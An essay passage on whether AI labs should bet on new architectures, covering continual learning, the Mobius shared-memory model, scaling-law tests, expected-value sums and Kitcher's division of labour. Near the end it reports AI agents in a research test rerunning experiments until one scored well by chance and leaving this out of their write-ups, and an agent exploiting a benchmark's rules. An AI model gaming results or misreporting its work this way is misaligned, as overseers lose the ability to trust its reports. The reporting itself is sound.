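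Sutton and Javed argue that the world is too big for any model to learn in advance, so a system has to keep correcting itself. Their algorithms learn from each experience without storing or replaying it, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Their long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts. Their criticism is of how today's language models are trained and how much energy that takes, so a better objective or more data would not address it.

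One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting: a network that trains on something new tends to lose what it knew before. Sutton considers this curable. In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the system also learns:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

If all weights share a step size of 0.1, a slope of 2 moves each of them by 0.2. Giving a weight that stores settled knowledge a step size of 0.001 reduces that movement to 0.002, while other weights can still change. It is difficult to identify which weights to protect before the old knowledge is lost.

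In February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Dario Amodei. Patel concluded that companies may be scaling the wrong thing, since a person learns to use everyday software without billions of dollars' worth of special exercises.

Amodei accepted much of this, including that pretraining uses trillions of tokens and that no person sees trillions of words. "There is a genuine puzzle here, but it may not matter", he told Patel. A language model starts from random weights, he argued, while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Once trained, he said, a model learns and adapts very well within a context of a million tokens.

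Patel asked why anyone still needs the exercises if models learn so well from context. Amodei answered that the exercises build general ability, which explains why a company would run many of them but not why a person needs so few.

The comparison with evolution also supports Sutton's view more than Amodei's. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have given us a store of knowledge comparable to a pretrained model's, but it could have given us a very good way of learning, which Sutton thinks is missing.

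This doesn't refute Amodei's main point, because an inefficient method may still succeed. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support him on tasks where a program can check the answers and generate as many exercises as the developers can afford. He was least sure about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Inefficiency would matter most where examples are scarce, for instance in learning how one small firm works. Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Neither he nor Sutton is a neutral judge, since Amodei has a company built on scaling and Sutton has one built on the alternative.

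### Core Automation: learning after release

Jerry Tworek used to be one of the strongest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and in 2024 he thought human-level AI might arrive in 2025. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. The Chinese AI publication 机器之心 summarised a long interview with them in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

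Tworek saw test scores rise quickly without a matching gain in reliability outside the laboratory. He attributes this to models' weights staying fixed after release, so that developers have to collect a model's failures and retrain it. A model can learn from its context, but the context fills up. Coding tools, for example, eventually have to compress theirs, and the model loses much of what it had learned. This is the weakness in Amodei's argument about long contexts. Developers can also keep adjusting the weights, but that is expensive and causes forgetting. Tworek instead wants an architecture that contains a learned procedure for absorbing new experience.

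Tworek also disagrees with Silver's approach. Someone learning to kick a football tries, sees where the ball goes and tries again, which is close to reinforcement learning. But someone learning mathematics reads definitions and thinks them through, often with no outside reward. He concludes that the brain probably uses several learning methods and that more reinforcement learning will not be enough.

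Anil criticises the limited depth of a single pass, which Merrill and Sabharwal had analysed in 2022. He calls written reasoning a patch that adds computation one token at a time, so the remaining problem is mainly inefficiency.

Headlines about the pair make stronger claims than they do. 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026) credits them with saying that the Transformer has reached its end and become the biggest bottleneck. According to the interview summary, a successor need not discard the Transformer entirely, and Anil added that a design has no practical value unless it runs efficiently on real hardware. In the interview they diagnose the problem and list requirements for a successor, but present no model to test. Sara Hooker, who coined the phrase "hardware lottery", has also founded a company, Adaption Labs, to build models that adapt as they work, Fortune (2026) reported.

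### Intern-S2-Mobius: one shared memory

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than most of these ventures by building a rival architecture and publishing a model. Its Mobius team starts from a common account of the Transformer, in which the small networks in each layer store knowledge and attention combines what they retrieve. Each layer has its own store, so the model can look up a given fact only when it reaches a layer that stores it.

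Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of the country where Chopin was born?" Its layer 40 stores the fact that Chopin was born in Poland, and its layer 15 stores the fact that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. By the time the model has retrieved "Poland", it has passed layer 15, so it has to write "Poland" as a token and start again from the first layer. Mobius puts all the knowledge into one pool that every layer can read, so layer 41 could look up Warsaw in the same pass.

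The team blames separate stores for slow recall, the heavy resources needed to add new knowledge, and difficulty in combining facts that the model learned separately. Slow recall is mostly an efficiency problem, while the other two limit what the model learns.

| Test | Result compared with a Transformer |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch | A similar score on MMLU's exam questions with 60% of the data |
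| 35 billion parameters, trained further from an existing model | Answers nearly four times as fast, with no loss of accuracy |
| A toy model, combining separately learned facts | About a twofold improvement |

The team claims a direct improvement only on the first fault and describes the evidence on the other two as indirect. Reaching the same score with 60% of the data means the Transformer needed about 1.7 times as much text. The saving in compute could be smaller, because reading from a larger pool in every layer could increase the compute needed per token. The two large tests also used different training procedures, so comparing them does not show how the advantage changes with size.

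Pathway, another company, is working on the same weakness with a 150-million-parameter model that reasons without writing its steps as text. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that developers have simply glued written reasoning on top of the Transformer. She also wants models to learn from experience, so her diagnosis is close to Core Automation's.

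### Noam Shazeer, the money and the possible tests

OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who worked on enlarging LSTMs before helping design the Transformer, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. The appointment suggests that OpenAI thinks a better design may exist, but it is weak evidence that the company expects the Transformer to fail, since one research group costs little compared with a large training run. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%.

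The sceptics' budgets look large but would not go far in a contest of size. At early 2026 prices, the billion dollars that AMI Labs or Ineffable raised would pay for about two of the largest training runs. Microsoft's billion in 2019 would have paid for 200 runs like GPT-3's. The new companies therefore need results that are convincing at a modest scale:

| Bet | Would count for it | Would count against it |
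|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Robots that learn new tasks from less data than systems that predict pixels or tokens, with a lead that grows with size | Ordinary models trained on text and video that plan physical tasks equally well for the same compute |
| Ineffable Intelligence | An agent that starts without human data and becomes useful outside games | Agents that still need a pretrained model to earn their first rewards |
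| Oak Lab and Core Automation | A model that learns a job over weeks of use and keeps its old skills | Long contexts and occasional retraining that serve users just as well |
| Mobius | The same saving in compute at several sizes, in other groups' tests | A saving that shrinks when larger models train from scratch |

Mobius is the easiest bet to check because anyone can download the model. According to its encyclopedia article, AMI Labs expects no saleable product for around five years. If OpenAI changes its architecture, outsiders may not find out.

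Language models may also find their own replacement. Marblestone told the publication Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model could do the research that solves it. He doubts this will happen soon, because such models would have difficulty coming up with ideas outside the approach that produced them.

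## How to judge whether a new architecture is worth pursuing

LeCun, Sutton and Tworek all start from something that today's language models do badly and conclude that AI needs a different approach. Critics of the perceptron and of GPT-3 reasoned in much the same way. The argument that a design has a known flaw, so nobody should scale it, depends on five premises:

- The flaw is real.
- A larger model will still have it.
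- Additions such as a new training objective, better data, outside tools or longer output will not remove it.
- The goal requires a system without it.
- A rival design lacks it and costs about the same.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five premises should be only about 33% sure that all five are true (0.8⁵), if the doubts are independent. If only the premise about a rival design fails, scaling up the existing design may still waste money, but there is nothing to switch to, and the money may be better spent looking for a way to fix the existing design.

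In the table, "yes" means that the premise held:

| Design and flaw | Real | Remains at larger scale | Remains after additions | Goal requires its absence | Rival at similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer perceptron: cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For this task, but not for vision in general |
| Cyc: people must enter the knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone tried | Yes | Not until language models |
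| LSTM: loses word order after about 50 tokens | Yes | Yes, at the sizes tested | Yes | Yes, for long texts | Yes, from 2017 |
| GPT-3: reads only from left to right | Yes | The harm shrank | The harm shrank | No | No, BERT could not write text |
| GPT-3: attention's cost grows with the square of the length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at 2,048 tokens | Not in 2020 |
| GPT-3: trained only to predict | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
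| Transformer: cannot do long chains of steps in one pass | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No, recurrent networks trained more slowly |
| Language models of 2026: weights stay fixed after release | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on the job | None yet |

The critics were right about every flaw, but all five premises of the argument held only for the LSTM, and only once the Transformer existed. Researchers did then switch to the Transformer, although at first mainly for speed. When the argument was applied to GPT-3, a different premise failed for each flaw. Later training dealt with the problems of the prediction objective, and the cost of attention hardly mattered at the lengths GPT-3 could read.

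The table relies on hindsight, since OpenAI published InstructGPT two years after GPT-3. But a laboratory can check much of this in advance. It can train a design at several sizes to see whether the flaw shrinks, and try additions on the smallest model that has the flaw. It can also list what its goal requires, and should revise the list when the goal changes. For example, quadratic growth became a good reason to change the design once software agents needed a million tokens.

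### Whether a gain survives growth

Advocates of a new architecture have to show that the flaw it removes matters for the goal, that no simpler change would fix it, and that the new design doesn't introduce a worse one. Linear attention, for example, keeps memory from growing with the length of the text but makes exact recall less reliable, so developers kept some full-attention layers. The advantage also has to last as models grow, because laboratories test designs on small models before spending their money on a large one.

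Branwen used a weaker test in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that what matters about GPT is "whether there is any way which it might work". That test was reasonable for GPT-3, because OpenAI could already forecast its loss. Almost any unbuilt architecture would pass it, so an investor needs a stricter one.

One way to judge a new architecture is to compare its fitted curve of loss against compute with the standard architecture's. If its loss falls at the same rate, it saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If its loss falls faster, it saves more as the budget grows.

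*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main improvements of the past decade into those whose advantage grows with compute and those whose advantage stays roughly constant. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The fitted curves imply a gap of about 77 times at the amounts of compute used in 2017. When the team removed four later improvements to the Transformer, such as its newer way of encoding word positions, the loss fell at almost the same rate with compute as before. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

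The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives a predicted improvement of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times. A gain measured for one change alone may therefore shrink when a laboratory combines that change with everything else it uses.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found a newer change whose advantage grows with compute. They start training with a shallow network and add layers partway through, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and finer ones later. At 10²⁰ operations, a standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much compute as the largest run used for their scaling curves. Its loss matched their prediction, and the compute multiplier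 had risen to 1.8.

The paper also reports that this model matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of tests with about a twentieth of the compute. Most of that gap must come from other improvements since 2020, because the model's advantage over a current Transformer was only 1.8 times. The projected multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations is much less certain than the forecast the paper tested, because it extends the curve another 8,000-fold.

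An architecture's early lead can disappear with more training. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, a 2026 study, compares how closely vision networks resemble the part of the brain that processes images. It found that with little pretraining, a recurrent network modelled on the brain did well and Transformers lagged, but that the gap narrowed with more pretraining and Transformers could overtake the recurrent network. Resembling the brain is not the same as being useful, but the pattern makes sense because built-in structure helps most when data are scarce. A laboratory that chose an architecture in a test with little data could pick the wrong one for a large run.

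### When small experiments predict large ones

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the most encouraging evidence that results on easy problems can predict results on hard ones. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the problem harder by enlarging the board without changing anything else.

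Jones used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He rated the programs by playing them against one another, and played the strongest against a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

Playing strength rose smoothly with compute on every board. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three, and each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Perfect play on a 9×9 board, four steps up from 5×5, therefore takes 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much compute. Jones then fitted his formula to the small boards alone and found that it accurately predicted the results on larger ones, with errors that shrank quickly as he added boards. Someone with only enough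 compute for small boards could therefore have worked out how much a large one would need.

Jones warned that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, with its simple rules. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found games in which larger AlphaZero programs fail to improve. They connect this with positions from the end of play being among the most common in training. The larger networks focused more on these positions, which matter less, and got worse at the opening moves. Jones also kept the learning method the same throughout, whereas a laboratory testing a new architecture has to predict how a different design will scale.

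Small experiments can also mislead when researchers tune them too little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and many combinations of training settings. With 4 combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 the law was unreliable, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were also harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers compare small models without enough tuning, the result may be mostly due to luck.

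Models with a few million parameters take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. If data grow in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used small models to revisit a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle, whether a Transformer should normalise its numbers before or after each operation. With hundreds of runs per design, which took as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, they found that normalising first was better at the sizes they tested and easier to tune.

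Their forecast for much larger models depended on an assumption about E, the loss that no model can avoid. Normalising afterwards eventually appeared to win when each design had its own E, but normalising first stayed ahead when both shared the same value. They therefore trust the comparison only near the sizes that researchers have trained, not at the far end of the curve, where a $500 million run would be.

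Some problems don't appear in these curves, such as those that MiniMax found only at larger scale and those that the Qwen team found only after the later training stages.

### A worked bet

Suppose a laboratory is planning a $500 million training run, and a new design has a compute multiplier of 1.26 on small models. That is the highest multiplier Li and colleagues measured for the versions of their branched Transformer that share a cache. If the multiplier holds at full size, the laboratory can reach the same loss for $397 million (500 / 1.26) and save $103 million.

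Suppose also that the chance of this is 20%, that $5 million of medium-sized tests would settle the question, and that adapting the software would cost $30 million. These three figures are only illustrative. The laboratory pays for the re-engineering only if the tests succeed, so in millions of dollars:

expected gain = 0.20 × (103 − 30) − 5 = 9.6

Four times out of five, the laboratory loses $5 million. The fifth time it gains $68 million. The result depends on the odds, and even more on the order of spending:

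| Chance that the gain survives | Expected gain, tests first | Expected gain, re-engineering paid for regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$1.3 million | −$29.8 million |
| 10% | $2.3 million | −$24.7 million |
| 20% | $9.6 million | −$14.4 million |
| 50% | $31.6 million | $16.6 million |

If a laboratory can run tests before committing all the money, the bet pays off on average when the chance of success is above about 7%, compared with about 34% if it has to commit everything at the start. Much of the bet's value therefore comes from being able to stop if the tests go badly.

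The bet is also sensitive to the multiplier. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, the combined gain was about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. If a laboratory's other improvements reduced the multiplier in the same proportion, 1.26 would become 1.17 and the expected gain would fall to $3.4 million. With a 20% chance of success, the bet loses money on average if the multiplier is below about 1.12.

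The tests may also be wrong. If they pass every design that works but also a quarter of those that don't, the laboratory wastes $30 million in 20% of cases (0.80 × 0.25). That costs $6 million on average and leaves an expected gain of $3.6 million. The loss would be larger if the laboratory then did the full run and the design turned out worse than the standard one.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts the saving from a better design on only one training run. A design that works can be reused, and if the same saving applied to two runs, the expected gain would be $30 million. Li and colleagues' branched models also need 19% to 34% less cache memory when generating text, which matters to a company with many users.

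In practice, a laboratory might still spend the whole $500 million on the new design and get the result of a $630 million run of the old one. With the usual scaling exponent of about 0.05, that lowers the loss by only about 1%, though a small drop can bring a large gain in abilities, as it did for Chinchilla.

An architecture's new abilities may matter more than the compute it saves. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, but they thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than such savings. A similar calculation in 2017 would have measured how much less compute it took to train a Transformer to translate, but not the ability of a larger version to learn new tasks from examples in its prompt.

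Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. In their own check, models with either placement of the normalisation step followed a common trend. If this held generally, a new architecture could bring new abilities only by making a lower loss practical to reach, and a careful comparison of losses would measure most of its value. The Qwen team's fault is a counterexample, at least for behaviour after later training.

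The sum also leaves out the cost of delay. If re-engineering delays a model by six months, the laboratory may lose more than $103 million in sales. A new design can also lose its whole saving if current chips run it slowly, which is an example of the hardware lottery.

### The designs nobody remembers

The 20% in the example is a guess, and the history of language models is a poor guide to the true figure because of survivorship bias. People write about the flawed designs that succeeded and forget most of the others. Suppose that 10 out of 100 flawed designs eventually succeed. If historians write about nine of the successes and nine of the 90 failures, half of the designs they cover will be successes, although the real success rate is 10%. A reader who learns only about GPT-3 would conclude that known flaws hardly matter.

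Measures of progress have a similar problem. Hernandez and Brown cite a survey by the researcher Katja Grace, who found that better algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much as better hardware in areas such as chess and physics simulation. She advised treating her estimates as optimistic, partly because people notice the problems where progress is fast.

Lists that include the failures give a better estimate of a proposal's odds. Most of the published changes that Narang and colleagues rebuilt made no meaningful difference, which suggests that a proposal has low odds if nothing else is known about it. The odds should be higher for a proposal whose gain holds at four sizes, as the branched Transformer's does, though nobody has measured how much higher.

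### Would the same money have made another design work?

Developers have spent billions of dollars on the Transformer since 2017, but few have trained a plain LSTM at a comparable scale. The Transformer's success therefore does not prove that the alternatives would have failed with the same money and attention.

Gundlach and colleagues' study comes closest to the missing comparison. Their tuned LSTMs fell further behind the Transformer as compute grew, so money spent on enlarging the 2017 LSTM design would probably have produced much smaller gains. Improving the design might not have closed the gap either. The later Transformer changes they tested had a roughly constant effect, worth less than a factor of ten in total, and similar improvements to the LSTM would not have offset a gap that was 77-fold and growing.

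But the experiment's largest models had about 29 million parameters, and the team deliberately left out newer versions of the LSTM. A decade of well-funded research might have changed how recurrent networks scale, rather than just giving them a constant gain. More money would probably not have made the LSTM itself competitive, but more research on recurrence could have produced Mamba and linear attention earlier.

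### Spreading bets across a field

Although a single laboratory wants the bet with the best expected return, a whole field may do better if some people take a worse one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They all choose the method they agree is more likely to work, and they never find the structure because only the other available method would have worked.

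Kitcher supposed that n people working on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly extra people help. If the two methods cannot both succeed, a community of N people should assign this many to the better one:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers, the two methods have 60% and 30% chances of working, and k is 0.1. Then about 53 people should use the better method and 47 the worse one. The chance that someone finds the answer is then 89%, compared with 60% if everyone uses the better method, because the last few dozen people add almost nothing to a crowded approach. In a community of only five, all of them should use the better method.

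Rival architectures can both succeed, as the hybrids show, which makes splitting less valuable. If the two outcomes were independent, the same split would give a 72% chance that at least one method works, which is still better than 60%.

Kitcher also found that selfish motives can produce a good split of researchers between methods. If everyone on the winning method has an equal chance at a prize, people will leave a crowded method for one with fewer competitors. In the example, about two thirds end up on the better method and a third on the worse one, and the community's chance of success is again about 89%. This can fail when a method needs many people to make any progress, because one person who switches achieves nothing. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory whose head can move a whole group at once. LeCun and Silver did something similar when each raised about a billion dollars for a minority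 approach.

Kitcher thinks Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it does not remove the conflict. Someone who cares only about the truth of their own beliefs has little reason to work on the less likely theory. Working on it is reasonable only for a member of a community that benefits from having somebody do it. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents could not move, and they turned out to be right.

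The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked in 2010 how long such disagreement should last. In models of the kind he used, scientists try whichever of two methods they think is better and learn from one another's results. Suppose a new method works 55% of the time and the established one 50%. The new method still has a 26% chance of succeeding four times or fewer in ten trials. If everyone sees that result at once, they may all drop the better method, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

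Zollman found two ways to keep both methods in use long enough that people "do not discard theories too quickly", in words quoted on Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* page. One is to limit the information that scientists receive, and the other is to give them extreme initial beliefs. Either can work alone, but using both makes the disagreement too stable, and the group never settles on the better method.

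The advice about limiting information is less certain than the general point. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) questions that advice, and results in such models can change with their settings, although temporary diversity helps in many of them. In AI, the models give us a reason to welcome stubborn people such as Sutton and LeCun, even if we expect them to be wrong. They also suggest a risk that two groups could each hold on to a worse design for years without seeing the evidence against it, because companies with strong beliefs now keep their architectures secret.

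### Can AI agents make exploration cheap?

Testing more ideas would be easier if AI agents could do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of this that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked them to invent a better method for the training that follows pretraining. The benchmark was a recent human-designed method that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from finding an idea to analysing the results.

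Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol apparently achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in their training data did better but still did not match the human method, so both finding an idea and carrying it out were difficult.

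Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored well by chance, and their records show they knew this would inflate the result. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

Two other experiments from 2026 support this. Prime Intellect also had agents work without the internet, and found large differences between models but no fundamentally new method. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers gave agents a much narrower task, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible. Fable set a record but also exploited the rules of the task. Agents seem better at improving results on a fixed metric than at finding new ideas, although Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

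Epoch tested a training method, and the result may not carry over to architectures. But agents could already help with the hundreds of tuning runs that Lourie and colleagues recommend, because those runs have a clear target. In the example bet, cutting the cost of tests from $5 million to $0.5 million would lower the chance of success needed to break even from 7% to below 1%, so a laboratory could afford to try many unlikely ideas.

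It could do so only if the tests were reliable. Suppose an idea has a 1% chance of working and the tests wrongly pass 5% of the bad ones. About five out of six designs that pass would then be failures, and the laboratory would lose $1.3 million on average for each idea it tried, mostly on needless re-engineering. Picking the luckiest run is especially dangerous here because loss falls so slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a run whose loss is 0.5% lower by chance looks like a compute multiplier of 1.1. A simple safeguard is to train every winning design again from a new random start and count only the second result.
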